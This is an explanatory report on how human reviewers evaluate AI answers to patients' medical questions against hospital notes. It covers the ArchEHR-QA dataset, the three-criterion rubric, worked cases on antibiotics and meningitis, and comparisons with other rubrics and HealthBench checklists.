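# Clinician review of AI answers to medical questions: judging relevance, use of evidence and added general knowledge

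## The task under review and why people judge it

Clinician review measures how well an AI system answers medical questions. People with medical training judge its answers against a rubric, a written set of criteria with labels and examples. Some reviews cover general health questions that anyone might type into a search engine. Others cover narrower questions, asked by a patient or relative about the patient's own care, which the system has to answer from that patient's electronic health record.

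Clinicians and patients both have reasons to want such answers. Patients send their doctors a growing number of messages through hospital websites, and *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) counts these messages among the main contributors to clinicians' workload. A draft reply that a clinician only had to check would help. Patients also ask chatbots directly, and OpenAI has announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). People who read these answers often struggle to tell whether they are sound or only plausible. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026) start from this problem in *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses*, the US National Library of Medicine's large review of AI answers.

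### What the systems have to do

Each system in that review received a patient's question, a clinician's short restatement of it, and an excerpt from a hospital note with every sentence numbered. The system had to answer in at most 75 words, or about five sentences, and cite the numbers of the note sentences that supported its answer. An answer that is based on a given source and cites it this way is called grounded. The citations let readers trace claims back to the note, which matters most when they have no medical training.

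The patients' questions average 91 words and include a lot of backstory, while the clinicians' restatements average between ten and eleven words. A typical excerpt has about 26 sentences, left after people removed paragraphs with nothing relevant to the question from a much longer document. The systems still had to read the excerpt carefully, but they did not have to search a whole record, so in that respect their task was easier than it would be in a hospital.

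### Building the ArchEHR-QA dataset

The questions and notes come from a dataset called ArchEHR-QA. No public collection held both patients' questions and the same patients' records, so Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026) joined two unrelated sources in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*. The questions are posts from HealthCareMagic, a public forum. The notes are discharge summaries, which hospital staff write when a patient leaves, and they come from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two research databases of de-identified records.

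To build the dataset described in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) first filtered forum posts for words such as "admitted", "emergency room" and "ICU", and read the results by hand. Patients and doctors often use different words for the same thing, so the researchers added standard diagnosis descriptions to both posts and notes before running a keyword search that returned ten candidate notes per post. They picked the notes that could plausibly answer the question, then edited the post to fit the note, leaving the note unchanged. The instructions for this step, printed with the preprint, give the example of changing a patient's age from 56 to 58. They also rule out any note that doesn't mention the major procedure a question is about.

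So the person who asked the question is not the person in the note. Soni and Demner-Fushman acknowledge this but reply that the information needs in the posts are real. That is a fair defence if the aim is to test whether an answer fits a note. But the mismatch means that nobody can ask the person who posted the question whether the answer helped. All the notes also come from a single medical institution.

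The researchers next worked with a licensed clinician to write the restated questions and label every sentence in the notes. They labelled a sentence "essential" if the answer must use it, "supplementary" if it offers support that the answer could do without, and "not relevant" otherwise. Other clinicians, hired through the company Centaur Labs, then checked the 3,450 labels and changed 797, or about 23%. Demner-Fushman, a physician, reviewed the result and changed another 576. In both rounds the most common change was from essential to supplementary. Trained readers therefore disagreed fairly often about which facts an answer must include, even before they had any AI answers to review.

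The hired clinicians also wrote a reference answer for each case, which software would later compare with the systems' answers. They had to cite every essential sentence, include only what the discharge summary explicitly stated, and write for a clinical audience, but they did not always follow these instructions. In a published example about a ruptured aortic aneurysm, the clinician added an uncited statement that the patient would die without immediate repair.

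Soni and Demner-Fushman described 134 cases in the dataset paper, 104 from intensive care and 30 from emergency departments. The current release of *ArchEHR-QA* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026) has 167 cases, including 33 new ones. Twenty are for developing systems, 100 are for testing them, and 47 form a second test set for 2026. The review used 100 cases.

### The antibiotics case

In one case, someone asks whether the antibiotics their 88-year-old mother received in hospital were necessary. She had no heart problems and was admitted after hitting her head. She spent time in intensive care, where she breathed on her own without a tube. Her blood count and blood pressure were normal, and she could eat.

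The clinician restated the relative's question as "Why was she given antibiotics during her hospital stay?" This shifts the question slightly, from whether the treatment was justified, which is what the relative wants to know, to why it was given. A system could answer the restatement correctly and still leave the relative in doubt.

The note excerpt has eight sentences, which hospital staff addressed to the patient herself.

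| Sentence | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The heading "Discharge Instructions" | Not relevant |
| 2 | She started in intensive care and moved to the neurology floor when she improved | Not relevant |
| 3 | Staff watch closely for brain swelling or bleeding after a head injury | Not relevant |
| 4 | Her scans stayed relatively stable; her alertness, memory and activity got better | Not relevant |
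| 5 | Her oxygen levels were lower than staff wanted, so they took a chest x-ray, which indicated that she was developing pneumonia | Essential |
| 6 | "We started IV antibiotics for this right away, and you improved." | Essential |
| 7 | Therapists saw her and recommended a short stay in rehab | Not relevant |
| 8 | In rehab she will work on her strength and safety | Not relevant |

The clinician's answer runs to six sentences. In the first five, the clinician explains that the patient had a lung infection, that low oxygen levels led to a chest x-ray, that the x-ray indicated pneumonia, that staff started intravenous antibiotics to treat it, and that she improved right away. Each of these statements cites sentence 5 or sentence 6. (The dataset paper gives sentence 5 for the x-ray finding. The table in the later review prints 6, which looks like a slip.)

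The sixth sentence concludes that the antibiotics were necessary, and it has no citation. No single sentence of the excerpt could support it, because nobody at the hospital wrote that they were. The clinician inferred it from the diagnosis and the recovery, presumably helped by the general medical knowledge that doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics. This is also the only sentence that directly answers the relative's question, so even in a simple case, a good answer may have to do more than restate the record.

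### Why exams and similarity scores are not enough

Developers often test medical AI on multiple-choice exams, such as the US medical licensing exam, because software can mark them instantly. Soni and Demner-Fushman cite research suggesting that models can do well on such tests by exploiting the format and matching surface patterns, and that the scores therefore overstate their clinical reasoning. Even on a perfectly fair exam, the model would only pick from options that somebody else wrote. It would not have to find sentence 5 among the remarks about scans and rehab, or decide what to tell a worried family in 75 words.

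Text-similarity scores come closer, since they at least use the written answer. Software compares the answer with a reference text and counts shared words or estimates shared meaning. But the score depends heavily on the reference text, as the 2025 competition on the ArchEHR-QA dataset showed. Soni and colleagues first scored the entries against text from the notes and questions, and a team called DMIS Lab came top of 24 with an average similarity of 48.8%. When the organisers rescored the entries against the clinicians' answers, DMIS Lab's similarity fell to 15.4% and it dropped to 19th overall. The organisers had also revised the sentence labels, which also affected the ranking, but DMIS Lab's score for citing the right sentences fell much less, from 58.6% to 52.8%.

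*Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025), the preprint of the review, lists 28 systems, including one with the same similarity scores, labelled M23. It has the lowest average similarity to the clinicians' answers and the highest to the notes, so its answers probably stay very close to the wording of the notes. Neither score shows whether the answers are good.

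Correct citations do not guarantee a correct answer either. In the dataset paper, Soni and Demner-Fushman reviewed by hand the best and worst answers from one of their own test systems, built on Meta's language model Llama 4. The answer with the highest citation score was for the antibiotics case. It cited only the two essential sentences, 5 and 6, and gave pneumonia as the reason for the antibiotics. But it also said the pneumonia was "shown by a chest x-ray that indicated low oxygen levels". The low oxygen levels were actually the reason for the x-ray, and a chest x-ray does not measure oxygen. The researchers marked the claim as refuted by the note and as conflicting with general medical knowledge.

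This error would also be hard to detect with a similarity score, because the answer uses nearly all the right words and only connects them wrongly. A person looking at sentence 5 can spot the problem quickly. Still, Soni and Demner-Fushman found in the same hand check that the automatic scores generally agreed with the quality of the answers. But they published only four answers from that check, and measuring the agreement requires a much larger set of human judgments.

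### Three criteria and 25,200 judgments

The reviewers who supplied those judgments applied three criteria to every answer:

- Does the answer address the question?
- Do the assertions in the answer, meaning its individual claims, use the evidence in the note and agree with it?
- Does the answer add general medical knowledge from outside the note, and if so, is that knowledge sound?

The Llama 4 answer passed on relevance but had serious faults in its use of evidence and in the general knowledge it added. It helps to grade the three criteria separately because a single overall grade would have hidden this difference.

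The review grew out of the 2025 competition, a shared task in which research teams build systems for the same problem and the organisers score them all on the same test cases. Twenty-nine teams entered 75 systems, and 24 of the teams described how theirs worked. In their overview, Soni and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard but say they had not done any because it takes a lot of time and labour, and the gap between the submission deadline and the publication of the proceedings was too short. They promised to assess each team's top submissions manually, on the same three criteria used in the hand check of Llama 4.

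For the study that followed, Soni and Demner-Fushman took 24 submissions from the competition and added four systems of their own. These used two openly available models, Llama 4 and Mixtral, each with two styles of prompt. Each of the 28 systems answered 100 cases, producing 2,800 answers. Three reviewers from a pool of 26 medical students independently judged each answer, giving 8,400 judgments on each of the three criteria, or 25,200 in all.

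The competition entries date from April 2025, and AI models have improved a lot since then, so the study is a poor guide to how well current systems answer patients. It is more useful as a large set of human judgments, on answers of very uneven quality, that researchers can use to test automatic evaluation methods. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 shared task again limited answers to 75 words and again used automatic metrics for its official scoring.

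## How a review protocol is built

Before any reviewer read an answer, Soni and Demner-Fushman had to decide what reviewers would judge as a single item, what to ask about it, which labels to offer and who should apply them. Every review involves these decisions, but researchers often don't report them. In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) examined 142 studies in which people judged the output of language models. Few of the studies included the checklist their reviewers used, and Tam and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers had enough training to apply it consistently.

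### Whole answers, sentences or assertions

A reviewer can give one label to a whole answer or label each part separately. Judging the whole answer is faster, but if four sentences are fine and the fifth is dangerous, a single label won't show where the problem is.

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, compared rating whole answers with rating them sentence by sentence. They used 100 questions that patients had typed into a health app, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the answers for correctness, relevance and whether they communicated risks. Three physicians saw each answer.

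Reviewing answers sentence by sentence made the physicians agree more about correctness, which fits what *LongEval* (2023) found for the faithfulness of summaries. But they agreed less about relevance. This makes sense because a reviewer can check the accuracy of a sentence about side effects on its own, but often needs the rest of the answer to see whether the sentence helps. Agreement about risks was poor either way. To judge risks, a reviewer has to notice missing warnings, which don't belong to any particular sentence.

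The physicians took about four minutes to rate a whole answer and nearly eight to rate up to six sentences of it. When Bologna and colleagues used only three sentences per answer, the time fell to roughly that of a whole-answer rating, and the results still correlated strongly with those from six. Using three sentences works well for estimating a system's average score, but it would be a bad way to clear a particular answer for a patient, since the error might be in a sentence that nobody rated.

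The choice of unit also changed which answers scored higher. When reviewers judged whole answers for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, the physicians' answers scored 0.78 and GPT-4's scored 0.92. When reviewers judged each sentence separately, the physicians' answers scored 0.99 and GPT-4's scored 0.98. The physicians wrote the shortest answers, so Bologna and colleagues suspect that reviewers mistook length for quality. They did not test this directly, but if they are right, the 75-word limit in the National Library of Medicine's review should have reduced the problem.

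In *MedRAGChecker*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) break each answer into single claims, which can be smaller than a sentence, and check each one separately. An answer typically yields three to five claims, such as "Ibuprofen may cause GI bleeding". They argue that whole-answer scores hide isolated mistakes that matter clinically. They also left whole-answer ratings of correctness and completeness out of their main human study because pilot reviewers agreed poorly on them.

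The drawback is that someone has to split the answer first. Ji and colleagues use language models for this, and a model can split an answer wrongly. Splitting can also make reviewers miss errors in how two statements connect. Bologna and colleagues warn that this can happen even when the answer is split into whole sentences, and give dosages as an example.

Soni and Demner-Fushman combined the two approaches. Their reviewers gave the whole answer one label per criterion, but based the evidence labels on what they found in individual assertions.

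### Three criteria with three labels each

| Criterion | Label | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer address the question? | Yes | It gives a full, direct and explicit answer |
| | Partially | It answers only in part, or implies the answer without stating it |
| | No | It does not answer the question, even indirectly |
| Does the answer use the evidence in the record, and how? | Yes | The evidence supports at least one assertion, or the assertion follows from it |
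| | No | No assertion uses the evidence |
| | Refutes | The evidence refutes at least one assertion |
| Does the answer use general knowledge? | Yes | It adds general knowledge that is in line with the question or neutral to it |
| | No | It adds no general knowledge |
| | Conflicting | It adds contradictory or incorrect knowledge, including hallucinations (made-up information) |

The separate criteria follow the practice of TREC, a series of information retrieval competitions organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Using only three criteria keeps the work manageable when reviewers have to rate thousands of answers. But none of them covers harm, tone or missing warnings, so an answer could get the best label on all three and still fail to tell a patient when to go back to hospital.

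Only the labels for the first criterion run from good to bad. For general knowledge, "No" is not a worse grade than "Yes", because an answer that uses only the record may be what the patient needs. These labels describe the kind of answer, which makes them awkward for researchers to convert into points.

The definitions also overlap. If the record supports one assertion and refutes another, the answer fits both "Yes" and "Refutes", and the rubric has no written rule for choosing between them.

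### Worked examples

The guidelines for reviewers give a short example for each of the nine labels. In one, the question is "Should I be worried about these symptoms?" and the answer is "Sometimes these symptoms occur with mild infections." The label is "Partially" because the answer is vague and doesn't address the person's own situation. Such examples are useful because reviewers can interpret definitions alone in very different ways. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites research on educational assessment in which raters interpreted vague criteria inconsistently or fell back on their overall impression.

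A mistake in an example would reach every reviewer. The guidelines include one longer case, called the gold standard. In it, someone writes that a friend with viral meningitis felt better yesterday but worse today, and asks whether this is normal. The system answers that viral meningitis symptoms can fluctuate and that the friend should contact her healthcare provider if her symptoms are severe.

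The guidelines label this answer "Refutes" for its use of evidence, on the grounds that the note ruled out viral meningitis and gave aseptic meningitis as the final diagnosis. But the note describes the meningitis as "likely caused by a virus". The two diagnoses don't conflict, since aseptic meningitis is meningitis in which standard tests find no bacteria, and viruses are its most common cause. The hospital had ruled out herpes simplex, which is only one of many viruses. A student who learned from this case could easily start marking sound answers as refuted because their wording differs from the note's.

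The guidelines' label for general knowledge in the same case, "No", is also doubtful. The claim that viral meningitis fluctuates isn't in the note, so the system must have added it. One of the short examples has a smaller error, using "Refutes" as a label for general knowledge instead of the rubric's "Conflicting". The published results don't show how much any of this affected the ratings.

### Who reviews, and how they learn the rubric

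A physician checked the ratings that each of the 26 medical students gave to the first five answers they reviewed, and explained anything the student had misunderstood. The team corrected obvious mistakes but kept legitimate differences of opinion. Only students who met the study's criteria took part. They then worked on their own, without discussing individual answers.

The physician checked only about 1.5% of the students' 8,400 answer reviews, or five of the roughly 323 that each student completed. Five is probably enough for the physician to notice that a student has misread the rubric. The physician is less likely to learn how the student handles rare problems, because reviewers chose "Refutes" in only 7.3% of judgments and "Conflicting" in 3.8%. The check also took place at the start, so it could not catch students who became careless later.

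Bologna and colleagues prepared their reviewers more thoroughly. Their six physicians went through two pilot rounds, in which anyone who disagreed strongly with the others had to explain why. The physicians also kept a codebook of definitions and real examples open while they worked. Asking for reasons is useful because reviewers can choose the same label for different reasons, which comparing labels alone would not show.

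Soni and Demner-Fushman acknowledge that their students had foundational clinical training but no independent clinical experience, and that practising clinicians might have judged differently. How much this matters probably depends on the criterion. Comparing an answer with a short excerpt takes careful reading, which medical students are used to. Deciding whether an added medical statement is correct, or misleading for this particular patient, depends much more on experience. The labels for general knowledge therefore need the most caution. The study has no sample rated by both students and practising clinicians, so it gives no estimate of the difference.

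Hiring practising clinicians would have cost more. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), researchers in Rwanda recruited six doctors with at least three years of clinical experience and paid them about $9.17 for each answer they rated. At that rate, 8,400 ratings would cost about $77,000. Bologna and colleagues hired physicians on the freelance platform Upwork for $25 an hour, or about $1.70 per whole answer, but they caution that some credentials could have been outdated, overstated or false.

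Tam and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers who resemble the people who will use the system. When the answers are for patients, this supports including patients as reviewers. A doctor can tell whether an explanation of pneumonia is correct, but is not the best judge of whether a worried relative will understand it.

### How many reviewers see each answer

With one reviewer per answer, researchers can't tell whether a harsh label reflects a bad answer or a strict reviewer. Two reviewers can reveal a disagreement but can't settle it. Three reviewers, as in the National Library of Medicine's review, usually produce a majority, but they can still split three ways when there are three labels to choose from. In that review, 167 of the 2,800 answers got one vote for each label on whether the answer addressed the question.

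Researchers can also add reviewers only for answers that remain unresolved. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), one additional physician's rating settled 2,537 of 2,770 such answers. This approach takes fewer ratings than giving every answer an extra reviewer, and it leaves a short list of hard cases for closer attention.

### What reviewers see

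Reviewers may judge an answer differently if they know it comes from a famous model or a doctor. Blinding hides this information from them. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues examined, 41 mentioned blinding, 20 were unblinded and 80 did not mention it.

Removing the model's name does not always hide which model wrote an answer, since chatbots have recognisable habits. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* (2026), a study of answers about bone stress injuries, also removed the models' typical opening and closing phrases and their reference lists. The disadvantage is that the experts judged edited text and could not consider the quality of the references.

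Researchers can also hide one part of an answer while reviewers judge another. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which systems wrote English reports from Chinese, Persian or Russian news articles and cited the articles they used. Assessors at NIST judged citations and content separately. For each citation, they compared the sentence with the cited article and decided whether the article supported it fully, partially or not at all. For content, they decided whether the sentence answered a question the report was supposed to cover.

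While the assessors judged the content, nobody told them whether the sentence had a citation, because the organisers didn't want that to influence the judgment. Citations could easily influence reviewers of grounded medical answers too. A sentence followed by "[5]" looks as if somebody has checked it, so a reviewer might be more generous about its relevance. Soni and Demner-Fushman don't report whether their students saw the citation numbers or knew which system had written an answer. The meningitis answer in the guidelines has no citation numbers.

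Designers also decide whether to show reviewers a reference answer. Thio, Lewis and colleagues (2026) did so in *Unlocking Electronic Health Records*, a study of a system that answers clinicians' questions about hospital records. They instructed reviewers to read the question, then a senior clinician's reference answer, then the system's answer. Providing a reference answer speeds up the work and gives all reviewers the same standard. But the instructions don't mention consulting the record, so reviewers might have no way to confirm a true fact that the system found and the senior clinician left out.

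The meningitis case in the National Library of Medicine's guidelines includes a question, a note excerpt and a system's answer, but no reference answer. This suits a review meant to test software that compares answers with a clinician's text. If the student reviewers had read that text first, they might have rated answers higher for resembling it, which would have made the software look better than it is.

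### Settling disagreements

The National Library of Medicine's review had no adjudication step, in which the students could have met to resolve their differences or a senior clinician could have ruled on them. Soni and Demner-Fushman list this as a limitation and suggest that practising clinicians could adjudicate in future work, though they expect some disagreement to remain.

Tam and colleagues recommend adjudication in QUEST, the framework they built from their literature review. After a first round of ratings, a panel of experts discusses the disagreements and updates the guidelines. The reviewers then retrain and rate again, until they reach a kappa of 0.7 or more. (Kappa measures agreement after subtracting what reviewers would reach by chance.)

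This produces clearer guidelines and a single label for each answer. But high agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. If reviewers had practised on the meningitis case until they all chose "Refutes", their kappa would have risen while their judgments got worse. Adjudication can also hide that an answer was a close call, which is useful to know when later deciding how well software should be able to match human judgment.

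Skipping adjudication is easier to defend when the goal is to rank systems, because individual mistakes partly cancel out over 100 cases per system. But a misunderstanding shared by most of the students would remain.

### Five-point scales

Many reviews use a five-point scale instead of named labels. Thio and colleagues had two hospital physicians use one to rate the answers to ten complex questions for accuracy, completeness, relevance and conciseness, and overall quality. The physicians also answered a yes-or-no question about safety. They had a written description of each level on the scale and were told to explain any score of 3 or below.

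For accuracy, 5 means no errors and 4 means minor inaccuracies that don't mislead. A 3 means noticeable inaccuracies, though the main point may still be partly correct. A 2 means significant errors that make the answer misleading, and a 1 means the answer is completely wrong or made up. These descriptions let a reviewer separate a slightly wrong date from a wrong diagnosis, which the label "Refutes" does not. But reviewers still have to decide for themselves what counts as "minor" or "noticeable".

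Even with such descriptions, two reviewers can give very different scores. For relevance and conciseness, one physician gave the ten answers an average of 4.2 and the other gave them 3.3. Both commented that the system was wordy, so they apparently noticed the same fault but disagreed about how many points to deduct for it.

Bologna and colleagues had a similar problem with their five-point scale, which ran from "Disagree" to "Agree". They merged "Agree" with "Partially Agree", and merged the two labels at the other end, because the finer distinctions added variation but no information. Their experience supports the choice of three labels in the National Library of Medicine's review.

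The safety item needs more caution. Neither physician marked any of the ten answers as unsafe, and Thio and colleagues call this a perfect safety record. But a system that gives unsafe answers 20% of the time would still have about an 11% chance of giving none in ten questions. The study also defines unsafe answers in two ways. In the main text, they are answers that invent a condition or medication, or contradict a known contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment). In the reviewers' instructions, they are answers that would have led to missed information and patient harm. An answer that omits a serious allergy would be unsafe under the instructions but perhaps not under the main text's definition.

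### The many criteria of Med-PaLM

Researchers still use the review criteria developed for Med-PaLM, a Google medical language model that is itself long out of date. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), which introduced the criteria, drew on focus groups and interviews with clinicians in the UK, the US and India. Reviewers judged whether an answer agreed with the scientific consensus, opposed it, or addressed a question on which no consensus existed. They also judged how likely the answer was to cause harm, whether anything important was missing, and whether it might be biased.

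These criteria fill several gaps in the three-part rubric, especially harm and missing information. But they were designed for general health questions, so they don't test whether an answer fits a particular patient's record. Rating answers on so many criteria also takes time. A comparison by Bologna and colleagues lists the Med-PaLM study as using 12 criteria and 140 questions, but only one rater per answer.

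Adding criteria doesn't always help reviewers distinguish between systems. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (2026), a study from Kenya, used 11. The language models scored close to one another on all of them, although on most criteria their scores differed from the clinicians'. On avoiding demographic bias, clinicians and models scored nearly the same, with the clinicians averaging 4.86 out of 5 and the models between 4.91 and 4.94. Such a criterion can still be worth keeping as a safeguard, but it does little to help anyone choose a model.

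QUEST is longer still, with 17 dimensions in five groups: quality of information, understanding and reasoning, expression style, safety and harm, and trust and confidence. Researchers tend to use only some of the dimensions, so two studies that refer to QUEST can measure quite different things. The bone stress injury study used seven. *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3* (2026), a study of answers about weight-loss surgery, relied mainly on accuracy ratings, considered harm only indirectly and did not assess style.

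### HealthBench's checklists

OpenAI took another approach in HealthBench (2025), a set of 5,000 health conversations for testing language models. Each conversation has its own checklist. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries took part. They wrote 48,562 criteria for these checklists, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026).

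Each criterion describes something a response should or should not contain, such as a fact or a piece of advice, and is worth between −10 and +10 points. The grader decides only whether the response meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available.

A checklist for the antibiotics case might look like this (the criteria and points are invented):

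| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that the antibiotics treated pneumonia | +8 |
| Says that a chest x-ray indicated the pneumonia | +4 |
| Says that the patient improved | +3 |
| Says that the antibiotics were meant to prevent infection after the head injury | −6 |

A response that meets all four criteria gets 9 points out of 15, or 60%. A response that says only that the antibiotics treated pneumonia gets 8 out of 15, or 53%. The first response scores higher despite its false statement, because points gained can offset points lost. *ClinConsensus* partly addresses this by giving no credit to a response that meets fewer than ten of the 30 criteria for each case. That would stop a very thin answer from scoring, but not a full answer with one dangerous claim.

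Specific criteria are easier to apply than general ones, since a reviewer doesn't have to work out what a "full" answer would be for each new question. But the physician who writes the checklist has to anticipate what might go wrong. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether checklists can distinguish original answers from answers containing hallucinations. On HealthBench, longer checklists produced fewer ties between the two, but the benefit of adding criteria levelled off. A made-up claim that nobody anticipated may not affect the score. Reviewers can apply the labels "Refutes" and "Conflicting" to any false claim they notice, including one that nobody anticipated.

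*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench does not clearly justify the weights it gives its criteria, or formally link those criteria to the medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. This approach works better for general medical questions than for a question like the daughter's, whose answer is in her mother's hospital note.

OpenAI had physicians judge whether responses met certain criteria, and used their judgments to test GPT-4.1, the language model that does the grading. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the 60,896 judgments, which were made by 186 physicians, usually two per case. They cover only 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across many conversations.

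The other criteria are far more numerous. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reuses HealthBench's checklists to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results. Of the 41,180 criteria that apply to the summaries it graded, 35,028 (85%) are specific to one conversation. The physicians' check therefore doesn't cover most of the criteria that determine a HealthBench score.

Later projects have changed the design in different ways. *Health-SCORE* (2026) groups similar criteria from HealthBench's tasks on health data and condenses them into 29 general ones, such as that a model should not fabricate claims. This brings it closer to a shared rubric. HealthBench Professional, which tests responses to clinicians, keeps a separate checklist for each of its 525 cases. *InclusionMed* (2026) adjusts its scores for length. Without this adjustment, a model might gain points by writing longer answers that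 meet more criteria.

For questions about a patient's record, the choice between a checklist and a shared rubric depends partly on whether clinicians should spend their time writing criteria or rating answers. At HealthBench's median of 11 criteria per case, physicians would have to write about 1,100 criteria for 100 cases before seeing any answers. Anyone could then apply those criteria to a new system without having to decide what a good answer contains. The shared rubric uses the same three criteria for every case, but each new system needs another 300 ratings. The ArchEHR-QA dataset already has part of what a checklist would need, since its clinicians marked which sentences of each note an answer must use.

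## Judging whether the answer addresses the question

The National Library of Medicine's reviewers first decided whether each answer addressed the question, because an accurate, well-cited answer can still be no use to the person who asked. The guidelines from Soni and Demner-Fushman give examples of the ratings. For "Yes", someone asks whether a problem could be a side effect of their medication, and the answer begins "Yes, fatigue is a known side effect of this medication class". For "No", someone asks whether a recovery timeline is normal and is told that "staying hydrated is important after any illness". The example for "Partially" is the vague remark about mild infections quoted earlier.

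The label "Partially" covers both incomplete and implied answers, and doesn't show which the reviewer had in mind. An implied answer only needs rewording, while an incomplete one lacks something the patient wanted to know.

### Deciding what the patient asked

The guidelines' short examples each contain a single one-line question. Real messages are harder to judge because they often contain several. Soni and colleagues print one from a patient who spent 15 days in intensive care with sludge blocking the bile duct. The patient was taking Udiliv, a medicine for dissolving gallstones, and a doctor advised ERCP, a procedure that reaches the bile ducts with a tube passed through the mouth. The patient asks whether the medicine helps flush out the sludge and whether ERCP was the only cure.

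The clinician restated the question as "Why was ERCP recommended to him over continuing a medication-based treatment?" This is easier to answer from the note, which describes the blockage and two ERCPs but doesn't mention Udiliv. The clinician's reference answer explains that doctors placed a stent (a small tube) to drain the duct, found it blocked a few days later, and removed it along with the stones. The answer doesn't mention medication, so the patient has to infer that the medicine would not have been enough.

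The sample system answer printed beside the clinician's answer opens by saying that medication alone may not clear the blockage. This responds to the patient more directly than the clinician's answer does, but the note doesn't support it. The system's answer also implies that Zosyn, an antibiotic, had been tried against the stones. Soni and colleagues don't label either answer, but a strict reviewer could reasonably mark the clinician's answer "Partially".

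In other cases the restatement drops more. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*, told annotators to identify the main information needs in a message and write one clear, focused question. Three results:

| What the message asks | Clinician's restatement |
|---|---|
| What is the best way to cure a mother with liver cirrhosis, whose doctor has suggested a transplant? | "Is she getting any treatment for the swelling?" |
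| What are the chances of survival, and the consequences, after bowel surgery, septicaemia and a second operation? | "What is the expected course of recovery after surgery and septicemia?" |
| Is a husband with tuberculous meningitis taking his pills the right way, and what should be done about his fever? | "Is there a specified order to take the prescribed medications?" |

The restatements omit the transplant, the chances of survival and the fever. A discharge summary probably can't show which cure is best, so some narrowing is unavoidable. But an answer could fully address the last restatement without mentioning the fever, which may be the most urgent part of the message.

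A grade could therefore depend on which version of the question the reviewer judged by. Soni and Demner-Fushman describe the criterion as whether a response answers the patient's question, and the long meningitis case in their guidelines shows only the patient's message. But the definition of "Yes" refers to "the provided question", and the systems received both versions. A student who judged by the restatement could give "Yes" to an answer that a student who judged by the message would mark "Partially".

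The organisers of the 2026 shared task made restating the patient's question in at most 15 words a separate task. *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Yurt, Karl and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is difficult because patients mix medical questions with long personal stories. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 13 teams scored 31.2 out of 100 for similarity to the clinicians' restatements. This low score is hard to interpret because a system can lose points either for picking the wrong question or for wording the right one differently. Majeedi and colleagues told their model to follow patterns that scored well, such as "Why was [X] recommended to him/her?" They came fourth, with a low score for agreement in meaning, and suspect that their questions were framed differently from the clinicians'.

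### The answer without a reason

In the antibiotics case, the relative's question and the restatement are so similar that a bad answer would be judged much the same against either. One system wrote that the mother received antibiotics "because there is no information available regarding the necessity of these medications". It added that the discharge instructions indicate some form of treatment plan may have existed. Both sentences cite sentence 1 of the note, which is only the heading "Discharge Instructions".

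Soni and Demner-Fushman list this answer among those rated worst for addressing the question, and comment that it doesn't do so even indirectly. The word "because" makes the sentence look like an explanation, but no reason follows. The system used neither of the note's two essential sentences.

Across all 28 systems, the reviewers' 8,400 judgments on this criterion came out as follows:

| Label | Judgments | Share |
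|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3,824 | 45.5% |
| Partially | 2,634 | 31.4% |
| No | 1,942 | 23.1% |

Fewer than half of the judgments found a full and direct answer, even though people had already removed much of the irrelevant text from the notes. Soni and Demner-Fushman attribute the low ratings mainly to systems that rephrased the evidence without addressing the patient's question. Their sample answer doesn't illustrate this well, since it hardly rephrases anything. A better example, invented here, would be: "She moved from intensive care to the neurology floor. Staff gave her IV antibiotics, and she improved." This answer agrees with the note but doesn't tell the family why she needed the antibiotics.

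They don't report how many low ratings had this cause, but the label counts show that the problem occurred. Reviewers found that the answer used the note's evidence in 6,941 judgments and that it failed to address the question in 1,942. There were 8,400 judgments in total, so at least 483, and possibly many more, must have included both findings.

The way teams built their systems may have contributed, though nobody has tested this explanation. Of the 24 teams that Soni and colleagues describe, 20 first selected relevant sentences from the note and then generated an answer. The organisers also at first scored answers on their similarity to the notes and questions, which gave any team that tuned its system to that score a reason to stay close to the note's wording.

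### A wrong answer can still be a "Yes"

This criterion tests whether an answer responds to the question, not whether it is true. If a system told the relative that the antibiotics were a precaution against infection after the head injury, the answer would be full, direct and explicit, but false. The other two criteria are meant to catch that error. The meningitis answer in the guidelines is labeled "Yes" on this criterion even though its evidence label is "Refutes". The 45.5% is therefore not the share of correct answers.

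In practice, reviewers find it hard to ignore a false statement. Soni and Demner-Fushman checked Llama 4's answers by hand for the dataset paper, including one for the case of the husband with tuberculous meningitis. The question was whether there was a specified order for taking the medications, and Llama 4 replied that the note mentioned none. The note did give a schedule for gradually reducing dexamethasone, a steroid. The reply was direct but wrong, so by the rubric's definition it should probably have got "Yes" for addressing the question and "Refutes" for its use of evidence. The researchers gave it "No" and "Refutes", partly because the statement was incorrect, which counted one error twice. If the people who designed the criteria did this, some of the students probably did too.

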